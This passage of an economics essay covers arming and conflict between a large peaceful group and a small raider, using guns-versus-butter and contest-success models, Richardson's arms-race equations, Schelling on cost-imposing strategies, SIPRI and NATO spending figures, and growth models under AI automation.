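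Bostrom thought the only lasting remedy against a rival like that was a singleton, a world order with a single top-level decision-maker. It could tax or ban the most dangerous competitors without falling behind anyone, because it would have no outside rivals. A smaller power that did the same would lose ground to others. Carlsmith also thinks the best futures would require some limits on competition, but he worries that the authority enforcing them could become totalitarian or stop all growth and discovery. A peaceful group might then keep its share of resources but lose much of its freedom to decide how to use them.

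## How much groups arm when their output can be taken

The two views differ on how heavy a peaceful group's defense burden will be, but the examples so far used an assumed figure. In an economic model, groups choose their own burdens by dividing their resources between arms and production ("guns" and "butter"), and who gets the output then depends on their arms. The burdens are very large when everyone's output can be taken, and small when most of it is safe.

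### Dividing resources between guns and butter

The economist Trygve Haavelmo described the basic choice in 1954. The version below follows Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*. Two groups have resources R1 and R2. Without knowing what the other will do, each turns some of its resources, g1 or g2, into arms. The rest produces output, one unit for each unit of resources, so total output is

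B = R1 + R2 − g1 − g2.

All of this output goes to whoever can hold it. A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's arms into its chance of winning, or its share of what is contested. The most common one gives group 1 the share

p1 = g1^m / (g1^m + g2^m)

and gives group 2 the remainder, p2. For a group that cares only about its average takings, a 60% chance of getting everything is as good as a certain 60% share.

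The exponent m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly an advantage in arms affects a group's share of the output. A group with twice its rival's arms gets 59% of the output if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 80% if m is 2. One way to derive the formula is to treat fighting as a mixture of strength and luck, in which case a higher m means less luck. Whatever m is, an unarmed group gets nothing if its rival has any arms. Two unarmed groups therefore won't stay unarmed, because either could take all the output with a single gun.

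To see how far they will go, suppose group 1 considers adding one more unit of arms. This would raise its share by m·p1·p2/g1, which is worth m·p1·p2·B/g1 in output. It would also reduce total output by one unit, of which group 1 would have received p1. Group 1 keeps arming until the gain equals the cost:

m·p1·p2·B/g1 = p1, which simplifies to g1 = m·p2·B.

By the same reasoning, g2 = m·p1·B. If both groups start with R, they arm equally and each gets half, so g = mB/2. Total output is then 2(R − g), which gives g = m(R − g), or

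g = R·m/(1 + m).

Each group spends half its resources on arms when m is 1, and two-thirds when m is 2. The groups divide the remaining output evenly, so neither gains share, and when m is 1 both are half as rich as they would have been without weapons. Both would be better off if they both disarmed, but in this model nobody can enforce an agreement to do so.

In practice, a raider can't take everything a group makes. Much of its output may be behind strong walls, protected by courts, or useless to anyone else. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018), in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War*, let the groups fight over only part of their output while each keeps the rest. Call the part that is open to capture f, and let m be 1. For equal groups, an extra unit of arms now brings in f(R − g)/(2g). It costs 1 − f/2, because a group loses the whole of any safe output it gives up and half of any contested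 output. Setting the two equal gives

g = fR/2.

If all output can be taken, each group again spends half of its resources on arms. If 90% is safe, f, the share that can be taken, is 0.1 and arms spending falls to 5% of resources. The formula leaves out the resources spent on the walls and courts that keep output safe, which are in addition to the 5%.

Two equal groups would match the world's military burden of 2.5% if only 5% of their output were open to capture. The 5% figure seems reasonable for states in peacetime, but low military spending could also have other causes, such as treaties or the fear of a destructive war.

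### When one group is much richer

Suppose the groups start with 70 and 30 units, all output is open to capture, and m is 1. The two conditions above, g1 = p2·B and g2 = p1·B, can both hold only if g1 and g2 are equal. Each group therefore spends 25 units on arms, half the average starting amount. This takes 36% of the richer group's resources and 83% of the poorer group's. The remaining 50 units go to output, and each group gets 25 despite the unequal start.

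Jack Hirshleifer (1991) named this tendency in *The Paradox of Power*. Poorer or smaller contenders often gain on stronger ones, rather than falling further behind, because they have reason to fight harder. Most of what they can win is somebody else's output, while the richer group would give up a lot of its own production by arming. The even split is an extreme case. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that it requires both groups to be indifferent to risk and neither group's production to depend on the other's. If either assumption fails, the group with more resources tends to arm more and win more, though the gap may still shrink.

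The poorer group must also be able to afford equal arms. At m = 1, this requires a quarter of all resources. A raider with 1% falls far short, so in the 99-to-1 case it puts its single unit into arms and produces nothing. The large group then has nothing to take from it, and arms only to keep its own output. If it arms with g units, its share is g/(g + 1) and total output is 99 − g. The condition for stopping becomes

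g = (99 − g)/(g + 1), or (g + 1)² = 100,

so g is 9. The large group spends about 9% of its resources on arms and keeps nine-tenths of the output, or 81 units out of 90. The raider takes the other 9 units, nine times what it could have made by working.

At m = 2, the condition is g³ + 3g = 198, so g is about 5.7. The large group has 5.7 times the raider's arms, and squaring that ratio gives it an advantage of 32 to 1, so it keeps about 97% of the output. Higher decisiveness makes equal groups spend more on arms, but it helps a rich group against a tiny raider. Hirshleifer found that the richer side increases its initial lead only when decisiveness is high enough. From a 99:1 start, m would have to be above about 3.7.

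The contest success function can also represent an advantage for attackers or defenders by giving one side's arms extra weight. The table shows what the large group spends and keeps under several assumptions. These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real conflict.

| Assumptions, starting from 99:1 | Large group's burden | Its share of output |
|---|---|---|
| All output open to capture, m = 0.5 | 11% | 76% |
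| All output open to capture, m = 1 | 9% | 90% |
| All output open to capture, m = 2 | 6% | 97% |
| 10% of output open to capture, m = 1 | 2% | 97% |
| All output open to capture, m = 1, raider's arms count 4 times | 16% | 80% |
| All output open to capture, m = 1, raider's arms count 100 times | 41% | 29% |

These results are much worse for the large, peaceful group than those of the earlier arithmetic, in which a cost-exchange ratio below 99 did it no relative harm. They differ because the earlier arithmetic left out theft. At m = 1, theft alone reduces the large group's share by nine percentage points, even though a unit of the raider's arms is no more effective than a unit of the large group's.

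The loss could also build up. Suppose each round's takings become the next round's resources, and neither group looks ahead. At m = 1, with everything open to capture, the large group's share falls from 99% to 90%, then 68%, then 50%. At m = 2, it takes seven rounds to reach 50%. If only 10% of output is open to capture and m is 1, the large group still has about 76% after twelve rounds. The decline stops at an even split because the two groups then have equal resources and arm equally. The raider would need better weapons or some other lasting advantage to pass 50%.

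A round in this calculation is the time it takes a group to put all its resources at stake, which might be many years. A large group that looked ahead would also spend more in the first round to avoid the later ones. So the sequence probably exaggerates the danger, but it shows why a rich group shouldn't assume that a first loss it can bear will be its only one.

When Garfinkel and Skaperdas reviewed this research, they knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions, and therefore of no measured values of m. Economists have often assumed that m is at most 1, partly because this makes their models easier to solve. This assumption favors small raiders. At m = 1, a gang with a tenth of all the arms takes a tenth of everything, which is far more than most criminal gangs take from a modern state. Either m is higher in such cases or most of the state's output is hard to take.

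Protecting output is therefore valuable to a rich peaceful group. In the 99:1 case at m = 1, making 90% of output safe raises the large group's final share from 81 units to about 94 and cuts the raider's takings from 9 units to about 3. The large group would gain even if the protection used up 12 units. Garfinkel and Syropoulos show more generally that better security harms any group with less than a quarter of total resources, even when the two sides settle peacefully. Poor raiders thus have a reason to oppose measures that would make the total larger.

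### Bargaining with weapons on the table

The model so far covers a single round. It has no investment, no threats about the future and no damage from fighting, and the same arms serve for both attack and defense. It also treats each group as one decision-maker, so it leaves out the difficulty of getting 99 allies to each contribute to defense.

If a war would destroy part of the output, both groups do better by dividing it peacefully. Garfinkel and Skaperdas ask how much the groups would still arm, which depends on how they bargain. If they divide the output according to their chances of winning a war, each has the same reason to arm as before. They save the output that a war would have destroyed, but they spend just as much on weapons.

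If a settlement instead gives each side what it could expect from war and splits the savings equally, arms matter less. If s is the fraction of output that would survive a war, equal groups spend sm/(1 + sm) of their resources on arms. At m = 1, they spend a third rather than a half if a war would destroy half the output, and about 9% if it would destroy 90%. The more destructive a war would be, the less groups spend on arms under this kind of peace, so long as they can reach a deal and keep to it. Norms against making threats can have a similar effect, since they reduce what a group gains by being better armed when it negotiates.

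Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) study when neither side would arm in a one-period model where peace means each side keeps what it has. Unarmed peace is easier to sustain when war is more destructive or output is more secure, because there is less to gain from a surprise attack. It would be harder to sustain with a machine raider that doesn't mind the destruction.

### What it takes to keep the peace year after year

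In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, Powell (1993) modeled two states that repeatedly decide, with no final round, how much to arm and whether to attack. He found conditions under which neither ever attacks. One of the peaceful outcomes is better for both states than all the others, and they can reach it with strategies that depend only on the current situation.

In a model like this, war has an immediate cost, but the winner gains its rival's resources and no longer has to arm against it. To keep the peace, each state therefore needs enough arms that its rival expects to gain no more from attacking than from continued peace, and any arms beyond that are wasted.

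*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, makes it possible to put numbers on this. It defines the offense-defense balance by how many times the defender's arms an attacker needs for an even chance of winning. Call this number x. Take two equal and very patient states, and suppose the winner of a war ends up with one and a half times its original resources, after paying for the war. The most dangerous attacker puts everything it has into a single year's attack, because one year's hardship hardly matters against a permanent gain. If the defender's burden is d, the attacker wins with probability 1/(1 + xd). It will stay at peace only if

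1 − d ≥ 1.5/(1 + xd).

The left side is what a state keeps each year in peace, and the right side is what it can expect from war. If an attacker needs ten times the defender's arms, a burden of 6% is enough to deter it. The required burden rises to about 16% if the attacker needs five times the defender's arms, and to 25% if it needs four times. Below about 3.7 times, no burden deters an attack. More arms would make an attack less likely to succeed, but they would also make peace so expensive that both states would rather risk a war that could end the spending.

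This illustration concerns equal states. A small raider has less to lose and could be harder to deter. In the 99:1 case, the raider owns 1 unit and could win 75 if war again wastes a quarter of the combined resources. By the same reasoning, it will attack unless its chance of victory is below 1 in 75. If attack and defense are equally effective, the large group needs 74 units of arms, or about three-quarters of everything it has. If an attacker needs ten times the defender's arms, the large group needs 7.4 units, or about 7.5% of its resources.

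The first figure is so high because, at a decisiveness of m = 1, even a heavily outgunned raider keeps a small chance of winning everything. At m = 2, the large group needs only 8.6 units when attack and defense are equally effective. Deterrence by strength alone can therefore be a poor way to deal with a small group that has little to protect. The majority may do better to disarm the small group, or to divide its own resources so that no single defeat could lose them all.

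A peaceful group might strike first. In *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, Fearon (2013) considers a democracy whose citizens don't want to exploit their neighbors, and a dictator who wants to take the democracy's territory. The democracy must pay for an army to keep the dictator out. This can give it a reason to conquer him, since removing the threat would let it spend less on defense.

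Caring more about the future can make groups more willing to fight. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-period model, the winner of a war in the first period gets the second period's resources without having to arm. If both periods matter equally and m is 1, the two sides prefer war whenever it would destroy less than a fifth of what they are fighting over. If they cared only about the first period, they would always settle. But patient groups that interact repeatedly can keep arms low by punishing anyone who breaks the arrangement, as long as neither can eliminate the other in a single attack. AI systems that plan over thousands of years might therefore be either unusually peaceful or unusually willing to fight, depending on whether a decisive victory is possible.

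### Why both states do worst in the middle

The deterrence calculation explains why both states get poorer as attacking gets easier, until they can't afford enough arms to keep the peace. It doesn't explain why their combined welfare recovers as attacking gets easier still, which makes the graph of welfare against the attacker's advantage U-shaped.

Wartime arming peaks when neither side has an advantage, partly because extra arms matter most in an even contest. When the two sides are equally armed and the attacker's arms count k times as much as the defender's, the effect of adding a little more is proportional to k/(1 + k)². This is a quarter when k is 1, but only about a twelfth when k is 10 or a tenth. A bigger army adds little when either attacking first or defending nearly guarantees victory.

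Wars also end sooner when attackers are strong. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* treats a war as a series of operations, each of which either decides the war or ends in stalemate. It assumes that the chance of stalemate is 1/(1 + k), where k is the effectiveness of attack relative to defense. A war then takes an average of two operations when attack and defense are equally effective, 1.1 when the attacker has a tenfold advantage, and eleven when the defender does.

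The paper uses Napoleon as its historical example. Against Austria in 1805, he could feed his army from rich farmland and force a decisive battle near the enemy's capital, so he attacked at once with the 210,000 men he had and won in a little over two months. Russia was poorer and much larger, which gave an attacker less of an advantage, so Napoleon spent half of 1812 assembling 685,000 men and their supplies. He lost most of them, and the war was far more destructive than the one against Austria.

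Only the two states' combined total recovers, and in a war between equals each still has a 50% chance of losing everything permanently. A group that wants to keep its share should therefore prefer heavy defense spending without war to a quick war, even where the quick war scores higher in the model.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe add several cautions. States are still best off when defenders have a large advantage, and uniting by agreement is better than uniting by conquest. Leaders have often overestimated how easy attacking would be. Germany expected a quick victory over the Soviet Union in 1941, as Iraq did over Iran in 1980, and both wars lasted years. The result also doesn't hold if war is so destructive that even certain victory isn't worth having, as when both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Neither side then attacks, however large the attacker's advantage.

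### What conflict costs an economy

Actual economies lose less than the half that the simplest model implies, but they can lose a lot. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) collects recent estimates. Benmelech and Monteiro, using data on 115 conflicts and 145 countries over 75 years, find that conflict reduces a country's GDP by a cumulative 13% on average in the ten years after it begins, compared with similar countries at peace, and by 20% for civil wars. Investment also typically stays low for years. Blomberg and Hess estimate that losses from conflict average 8% of consumption over thirty years, and about half of consumption in many poor countries.

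These figures mix destruction, spending and lost trade, so they don't measure defense burdens. They also don't show who gained, if anyone did. The effect on shares depends mostly on whether the losses are permanent, and the evidence on that is mixed. Japan and Germany recovered from the Second World War. Within Vietnam, the regions that the United States bombed most heavily were no poorer than the others 25 years later. These look like one-time losses that good institutions can even reverse. But where investment stays low, the loss grows with time.

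Insecurity discourages investment even without a war. A group that expects to keep only half of any extra output will turn down projects that would be profitable if it could keep everything. If a factory returns 5% a year and raiders take half of that, the owner earns 2.5% and may prefer to spend the money on consumption or guns instead. If only 10% of output can be taken and the two sides divide that evenly, the owner keeps 95% of the return and the effect on investment is small.

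Organized crime grew suddenly in the southern Italian regions of Apulia and Basilicata in the 1970s. According to research that Skaperdas and Vaidya summarize, GDP per person from 1975 to 2007 was 16% lower than in a weighted mix of similar Italian regions without this growth in crime. Much of the damage came through lower private investment. That lost investment left everyone worse off, whereas extortion payments alone would have moved money from one owner to another.

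Insecurity is especially bad for innovation. In the guns-versus-butter model, the more productive group arms less because it gives up more output for each gun, so it gets a smaller share. Suppose two groups have equal resources, m is 1 and everything is open to capture. One group then invents a way to produce four times as much from the same inputs. In the new equilibrium, it spends 42% of its resources on arms while its rival spends 83%, and it gets only a third of the output. It gets just 22% of the total gain from its invention, and its rival gets the other 78%. A peaceful group in this position would have good reason to invest in better weapons or better locks rather than more productive methods, until it could keep what its inventions produced.

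Trade can strengthen a rival too. *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) models two countries that divide their income between consumption, productive investment and weapons for a possible future conflict. The smaller country gains relatively more from trade, and also arms more than its size would suggest. If the larger country is big enough, it does better to stop trading, even though this makes it poorer today, because its partner would spend part of the gains on weapons to use against it.

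## Whether arms races keep raising the burden

A group that plans ahead stops arming once another weapon would cost it more than the weapon brings in. Governments may be less careful, and if each side buys weapons only because the other has them, the burden could keep rising until one side goes bankrupt or starts a war.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for this process while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War, which many people blamed on competitive arming. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) cites Britain's prewar policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined as an example of one country reacting to others.

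### Richardson's two equations

Call the two sides' levels of arms x and y. In Richardson's model they change over time as follows (the letters have new meanings here):

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction strengths k and l measure how much each side arms in response to the other's weapons. The fatigue terms a and b measure how much the cost of a side's own weapons slows its arming. The grievances g and h make each side arm even if the other has no weapons.

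Arms stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. The first equation then gives x = (ky + g)/a and the second gives y = (lx + h)/b. Substituting one into the other gives the resting level

x* = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl).

The race settles at this level if ab is greater than kl, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction.

Suppose a, b, g and h are all 1. If neither side reacted to the other, each would settle at 1 unit of arms. With reaction strengths of 0.5, each settles at 2 units, with 0.9 at 10, and with 0.99 at 100. Near the threshold, slightly stronger reactions leave both sides far more heavily armed, and the race takes longer to settle. If time is in years, the gap to the resting level halves every 1.4 years when the reaction strengths are 0.5, but every seven years when they are 0.9. A race that will eventually settle can therefore keep raising both sides' arms for decades.

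If the reaction strengths are exactly 1, each side adds one unit a year forever. At 1.1, arms grow exponentially, at a rate that approaches 10% a year. The formula for x* then gives −10, which isn't a possible level of arms.

Goodwill, represented by setting g and h to −1 instead of 1, changes this. With reaction strengths of 1.1, the formula gives 10, but the two sides stay at 10 only if they start exactly there. If both start above it, they arm without limit, and if both start below it, they disarm. If an agreement once brought both sides below 10, they would therefore keep disarming without further effort.

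Even exponential growth in arms doesn't always raise the defense burden, because the economy may grow too. If arms and output both grow by 10% a year, the burden stays constant. If output grows by only 3%, the burden doubles about every ten years. Starting from the world's current 2.5%, the burden would then reach Ukraine's current 40% in about forty years.

An arms race is harder to stop when more rivals take part. Two countries with fatigue of 1, grievances of 1 and reaction strengths of 0.6 settle at 2.5 units of arms each. If a third country joins and each reacts with the same strength to both of the others, each country's total reaction is 1.2. This exceeds its fatigue of 1, so arms grow without limit, although any two of the countries would have settled by themselves. The burden on 99 peaceful groups therefore depends heavily on whether they fear each other as well as the raider.

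A group with no grievance of its own still arms in response to its rival. If its grievance term g is 0, the other terms are 1 and the reaction strengths are 0.5, the group settles at two-thirds of a unit of arms and its rival at one and a third. If the two are equally rich, the group has the lighter burden and gains share.

### How the model fares against real rivalries

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two alliances that went to war in 1914. Between 1908 and 1914 their spending grew exponentially, as it would in a race that doesn't level off. He also noted that other wars had broken out without an arms race beforehand.

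Exponential growth is weak evidence, though, because other causes can produce it. Smith notes that each country's arms industry might push up spending at home whatever the rival does, or both countries might be reacting to a third. A better test is whether one side's past spending helps predict the other's. *Arms Race Modeling* applied this kind of test to twelve pairs of spending records commonly described as arms races and found that in most of them the two sides' spending was independent.

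India and Pakistan fit the model better. From 1962 to 1997, their spending followed a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction that seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Smith concludes that evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type is limited. The results also depend on choices such as the exchange rate and the years covered, so a researcher can keep adjusting those choices until the model appears to work.

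Countries may still respond to their rivals' military spending. Clements, Gupta and Khamidova (2021), in *Military Spending in the Post-Pandemic Era*, sorted 138 countries by the path of their military spending from 1970 to 2019. They found that countries were more likely to spend little if their neighbors did, while membership in a military alliance made no discernible difference.

Military spending patterns suggest that arms races have mostly stabilized rather than kept escalating. In 77 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, spending leveled off at about 2–2.5% of GDP. In another 41, it fell to slightly less than 1%. It climbed to about 5% only in a group of 20 high-conflict countries. The data end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which has since pushed some countries out of these groups.

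The model's main weakness is that its two sides react mechanically. Richardson acknowledged this, saying the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A government that thought ahead would realize that building new battleships will prompt its rival to build more. It might then hold back, offer a deal or attack before the rival catches up. The equations also contain no budget, so a country's arms can exceed everything it produces. Economists usually fix this by adding national income to the equations.

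A small raider that planned ahead wouldn't join such an arms race, since it couldn't afford to match the majority's weapons. Smith describes an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that when weapons become more effective with scale, the leading side's advantage grows and weaker sides turn to other methods, such as terrorism. The raider's best hope is an attack that costs far less to carry out than to stop.

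### Making a rival spend

The economist Thomas Schelling examined this strategy in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967). People had asked him whether he would buy a $100 nylon vest to stop a five-cent bullet, as if the ratio of 2,000 to 1 made the vest a bad purchase. He answered that anyone who values his life will obviously buy the vest. The ratio matters to the person buying the bullet, who has wasted his five cents if the vest is cheap but has made a splendid investment if it is expensive, even if the bullet never hurts anyone.

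A vest lasts for years, though, so a second bullet may not force anyone to buy another vest. An interceptor missile can be used only once, so each further attack can force the defender to buy another.

Schelling was responding to another economist, Frederic Scherer, who argued that a country should count its enemy's costs as its own gains only if the enemy's military budget is fixed or the aim is to ruin the enemy's economy. With a fixed budget, every dollar spent on vests is a dollar less for guns. If the budget can grow, the government raises taxes or borrows to buy the vests and keeps the guns. Its citizens pay, and the country that made the threat gains no military advantage.

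For a group's share of resources, the two cases are almost reversed. If the defense budget is fixed, the burden doesn't rise, although the group becomes weaker wherever it took the money from. If the budget grows, the burden rises, and the group's growth may slow if the money comes out of investment. A larger budget might therefore help a raider who can wait, even if it makes an immediate attack harder.

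The bombing of Germany in the Second World War diverted German guns and aircraft from the front to air defense. At the height of the campaign, defense against air attack took up to a third of all German military production, according to a study by Burton Klein that Schelling cites.

An attacker can divert a rival's spending into defense only if the defense is worth buying. Schelling wrote that the attacker wants the defense's price to be "low enough to be attractive, high enough to be costly". If protecting a city costs too much for the safety gained, the government will leave it exposed and spend the money on something else. A country might even prefer its cities to be impossible to defend, because an opponent who only wanted to make it buy defenses would then have no reason to threaten them. But that would offer little protection against a raider that gains by looting or destroying the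 cities.

Even with a fixed budget, the cost a threat imposes can be a poor guide to what the threat achieves. In one of Schelling's examples, a rival wants fifty missiles to survive an attack, so it plans to buy a hundred at $1 each, expecting half to survive. Its opponent then invents a device that would leave only a quarter of them. The rival could double its order for another $100, but instead it buys fifty missiles that always survive, at $2.20 each, for $110. The device has cost it only $10. However, the rival now has fifty missiles to use in a first strike instead of a hundred, which may be worth far more to the opponent than the $10.

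Suppose the rival could also buy a flimsy missile for 53 cents, of which a quarter would survive with or without the device. Two hundred of these cost $106, so the rival buys them instead. The opponent has again imposed a small cost, but now faces twice as many missiles as before. Schelling concluded that unless the two sides' interests are completely opposed, an enemy's costs don't reliably show even whether one has gained or lost. A raider trying to bankrupt a peaceful group has the same problem, because the group may respond with a cheaper defense, an alliance or a counterattack.

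### What the world has spent

The defense burden is military spending as a share of output. People also measure military spending in dollars and as a share of the government budget, but neither measures the burden, and the three can move in different directions. Suppose a country produces $100 billion, its government spends $20 billion, and $3 billion of that goes to the military. Years later the country produces $200 billion, the government spends $60 billion, and the military gets $5 billion. Military spending has risen by two-thirds, but it has fallen from 3% to 2.5% of output and from 15% to about 8% of the budget.

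By that measure, the world's burden fell for most of the past sixty years. The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, collected estimates that put it above 6% of world output in the 1960s, between 3.8% and 4.5% in the 1970s and 1980s, and at about 2.2% in 2022. The early figures are rough because SIPRI has no world total before 1988 for lack of Soviet data, according to Our World in Data. Clements and colleagues, who gave every country equal weight, found a similar decline in the average country, from 3.6% of GDP in 1970–90 to 1.9% in 2010–19.

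The burden has since begun to rise again. SIPRI reports that the world spent $2,887 billion on its militaries in 2025, the most it has ever recorded and the eleventh annual increase in a row. After inflation, that was 2.9% more than in 2024 and 41% more than in 2016. The world's burden rose from 2.4% of GDP in 2024 to 2.5% in 2025, its highest level since 2009, while the average share of government spending that went to the military fell from 7.0% to 6.9%.

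Country by country, SIPRI's figures show how little a rise in dollars reveals about the burden.

| | Change in spending, 2016–25, after inflation | Share of GDP, 2016 | Share of GDP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | +41% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| United States | +11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China | +62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| India | +39% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | +12% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| Germany | +118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
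| Russia | +96% | 5.4% | 7.5% |

China has increased its military spending for 31 years in a row, the longest streak on record for any country. But over the past decade its economy has grown just as fast, so the military hasn't taken a growing share of output. Rivals are still right to worry about the weapons, because spending in dollars has risen rapidly.

Defense burdens rise fastest in wars and usually fall afterwards. Our World in Data's *Long-run trends in military spending and personnel* shows peaks of up to 40% of national output in the two world wars. The International Monetary Fund's *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (2026) reports that large buildups since the Second World War have typically lasted nearly three years and added 2.7 percentage points of GDP to defense spending. That is a large increase, but such short buildups are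 hard to reconcile with arms races that raise the burden indefinitely.

The burden fell partly because one of the two main Cold War rivals collapsed, so the past decline doesn't guarantee that the next arms race will settle at a low level. The UN projects that, on current trends, world military spending could reach $4.7 trillion to $6.6 trillion a year by 2035. If the world economy grows by 3% a year in the same units, the burden would be about 3.0% to 4.3% of world output. The upper figure is within the range of the 1970s and 1980s.

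### NATO's 5% and the squeeze in Washington

Much of the recent increase comes from Europe, where governments are reacting to Russia's war in Ukraine and to doubts about American protection. In June 2025 NATO members pledged to spend 5% of GDP a year on defense and security by 2035, up from a previous target of 2%.

Under the pledge in NATO's declaration (NATO, 2025), members must spend at least 3.5% of GDP on core defense. Up to 1.5% can go to protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, and supporting innovation and the arms industry. Direct aid to Ukraine's defense also counts toward the pledge. The members will review the plan in 2029.

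SIPRI warns that the loose definition of the 1.5% invites "creative accounting", citing Italy's reported attempt to include a bridge to Sicily. So 5% probably overstates the coming military burden. But some of the extra items, such as defending computer networks, belong in a full measure of the defense burden.

Spending is already rising quickly. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) reports that Canada and the European members raised core defense spending by nearly 20% in 2025, and forecasts that five members will reach the 3.5% level in 2026. Scherer had these growing budgets in mind. Germany has exempted military spending above 1% of GDP from its limit on government borrowing, and Britain has cut foreign aid to help pay for its military. But even if every member reached 5%, each would still spend a smaller share of its output on defense than Russia did in 2025.

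The three measures diverge most sharply in the United States. American military spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine, and SIPRI counts such aid as American spending. A SIPRI director quoted in *Global military spending surges and reaches record high* (Höller, 2026) expects the drop to be short-lived. Congress had already approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, and President Trump's proposal could raise that to $1.5 trillion in 2027.

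In November 2026, Brookings warned in *In a dangerous world, defense spending will be squeezed* (2026) that the federal budget had little room for more defense spending. Pringle (2026), in *America's defense budget is being squeezed to its lowest share*, reports Brookings' finding that defense has fallen from 49% of the federal budget in 1962 to 13%. Defense spending was 2.8% of GDP in 2026, and Brookings expects it to be about 3% through 2030. In dollars, however, it rose by $48 billion in fiscal 2026, to $917 billion.

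Defense's share of the budget has fallen mainly because other spending grew faster. Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, the main programs for pensions and health care, cost nearly $3.5 trillion in fiscal 2026, and interest on the national debt cost another $1.14 trillion. To give defense 49% of today's budget again, Congress would have to spend about $3.5 trillion on it, roughly as much as it now spends on those three programs.

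## Whether military spending slows economic growth

Most countries have spent a few percent of output on their militaries for decades. Whether this steady burden causes a one-time loss of output or slower growth depends on how investing a little less every year affects an economy, and the two standard models of growth predict different effects.

### Diminishing and constant returns

In Robert Solow's 1956 model, an economy produces output with workers and capital, such as machines and buildings. Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, and machines wear out. Eventually, investment only replaces worn-out capital and equips new workers. From then on, the economy's growth rate depends only on how fast its workforce grows and its technology improves.

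Suppose a country starts spending 10% of its output on defense and invests the same fraction of the rest as before, so investment falls by 10%. If s is the fraction of output invested and α is capital's share of income, long-run income is proportional to s^(α/(1 − α)). Capital's share is about a third, so the exponent is about one-half, and the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95. The country loses about 5% of its long-run income, in addition to what it spends on defense, but eventually grows as fast as it did before.

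In the AK model, output Y is proportional to capital K (Y = AK), so doubling the machines doubles the output, however many there already are. If investment adds 8% a year to the capital stock and wear removes 5%, the economy grows by 3% a year. If investment falls by 10%, it adds only 7.2%, and growth drops permanently to 2.2%. After a century, the economy is less than half as large as it would have been.

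A 10% burden removes more than a quarter of this economy's growth because the burden does not reduce wear. The simpler growth formula used so far leaves out wear, so it understates the danger. Under that formula, a raider with 1% of resources and no burden would have to grow 10^20-fold to catch up with a peaceful group whose burden is 10%. At these rates of investment and wear, it would have to grow only some tens of millions of times over. In the Solow model, the raider never catches up this way. If both sides have the same technology, the ratio of peaceful to raider resources falls from 99:1 to about 94:1 and stays there.

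A few decades of data can't easily show which model is right. With the same rates of investment and wear, growth in the Solow economy would also fall at first, from 3% to about 2.7%, and half of the eventual loss would take about 13 years to appear.

### What automation would change

In the Solow model, returns to capital diminish because the number of workers doesn't grow with the number of machines. A clerk's second computer is less useful than the first. But if a computer can do the clerk's whole job, buying another one also adds another clerk, and output can keep growing in proportion to investment. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, AI gradually turns labor into something an economy can accumulate, which moves the economy toward this pattern, called AK growth.

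As machines gradually take over more work, capital's share of income would rise, which would make the loss from lower investment larger but slower to arrive. The table shows the Solow formula's results for a 10% cut in investment, with the same growth and depreciation rates as before.

| Capital's share of income | Eventual loss of income | Time for half the loss to appear |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 5% | 13 years |
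| One-half | 10% | 17 years |
| 80% | 34% | 43 years |
| 90% | 61% | 87 years |
| 100% (AK) | No limit | Never levels off |

At a capital share of 90%, the loss is still one-time in principle, but a group could fall behind for centuries before its share leveled off.

Growth might even accelerate. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy that accumulates both data and capital, which lets it automate more tasks. Either one alone produces only finite growth, but together they make output infinite in a finite time. If the model were literally true, a group slightly delayed by its defense burden would have almost no share left when its rival's output became infinite. Real economies would run short of materials first, but a small delay could still leave the group with a much smaller share if the leader claimed those materials.

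One objection to the automation argument is that machines may not replace workers readily enough. *Data-Driven Automation* notes that growth driven by capital typically requires them to do so. If an economy still needs people for a few essential tasks, those tasks hold back everything else, and returns diminish again. *GATE* avoids the problem by assuming that AI can perfectly substitute for all human labor once automation is complete.

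Land, ores and energy don't multiply with investment either. If their owners received a tenth of all income in a fully automated economy, capital's share could not rise above 90%. A civilization spreading through space could get more land by investing in probes, so it might stay close to the AK model until it ran out of reachable stars.

*GATE* also leaves out the automation of research. If each group keeps its discoveries to itself, a military burden that slows its research could slow its growth for a long time, even if returns to capital diminish. If discoveries spread to everyone, they raise both sides' incomes without changing their shares. So automation probably makes a steady burden more dangerous, but nobody knows how close it would bring an economy to the AK case.

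### Growth that rises and then falls

The AK model so far assumes that military spending contributes nothing to production. Chakraborty (2026), in *The Economics of War*, adds the possibility that some of it pays for useful research, while too much draws scientists away from civilian work and distorts the economy. If m is the military burden, the growth rate in the main example is

g = 0.06(1 − m)(1 + 5m − 60m²) − 0.05.

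The factor 1 − m is the output left for civilian use, the last bracket is the effect on productivity, and 0.05 is wear. Growth is 1% a year with no military spending. It peaks at about 1.4% when military spending is 3.2% of output, returns to 1% at 6.5%, and reaches zero just below 10%. In this model, a peaceful group that spent 3% of its output on defense would outgrow a raider that spent nothing.

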